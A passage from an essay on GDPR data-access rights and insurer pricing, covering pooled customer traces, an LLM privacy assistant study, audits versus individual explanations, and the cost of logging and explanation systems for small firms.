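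People can combine their traces, as Uber drivers did with their ride records. A consumer organisation could compare the traces of 500 customers and look for mistakes that recur in certain neighbourhoods. Article 80 of the GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. But the customers who volunteer may not be typical, so an authority with access to all the insurer's records could look for recurring mistakes much better.

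Software can also do some of the work. *Privy* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser assistant that uses a language model to find the rights described in a website's privacy policy, then takes the user to the right page or drafts an email for her. Across 14 websites, it completed 96.3% of privacy tasks in an average of 3.2 steps. In a study with 15 users, people who had struggled on their own consistently completed tasks with its help. An assistant like this could help a customer send her request, but she would still have to judge whether the insurer's answer was right.

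Zieglmeier and Pretschner argue that complete oversight may not be necessary, because even a small chance of detection could deter companies from misusing data. That is plausible, but they had not yet tested it, and a company has little to fear from detection if it brings no consequences.

Edwards and Veale favoured measures such as impact assessments and certification, and they are right that individual explanations can't replace audits. But an audit could show that the app is accurate for 95% of customers without helping someone in the other 5%. She needs to see her own trace to find out that a mistake is costing her €60 a year. The insurer can use the same records for audits and individual explanations.

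### What it would cost a small firm

Zieglmeier and Pretschner report that two junior developers spent about 45 working days on their system's display and 32 on the service that stores the logs. Adding logging to an analysis tool took a day or less.

At an assumed €400 a day, the 77 days for the display and the storage service would cost €30,800. That is about €15 per customer for an insurer with 2,000 customers, but less than two cents for one with two million. The real cost would be higher because the prototype doesn't explain algorithmic decisions and the estimate excludes maintenance and the employees who review complaints. Firms can reduce the cost by reusing the published code or sharing a system.

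One expert told Khedkar and colleagues that start-ups with little money fill in Word and Excel templates for their GDPR documents, while richer clients use specialised software.

A small insurer could use a template for explanations too. For each quote, it could save the input values, formula version, score and price in a database row, and use them to fill in a letter like the mock screen above. It would need to keep the readings behind the estimates for a while and have someone answer the replies. But it wouldn't need an interactive display, since the customer could find the mistake about her nights just as well on paper.
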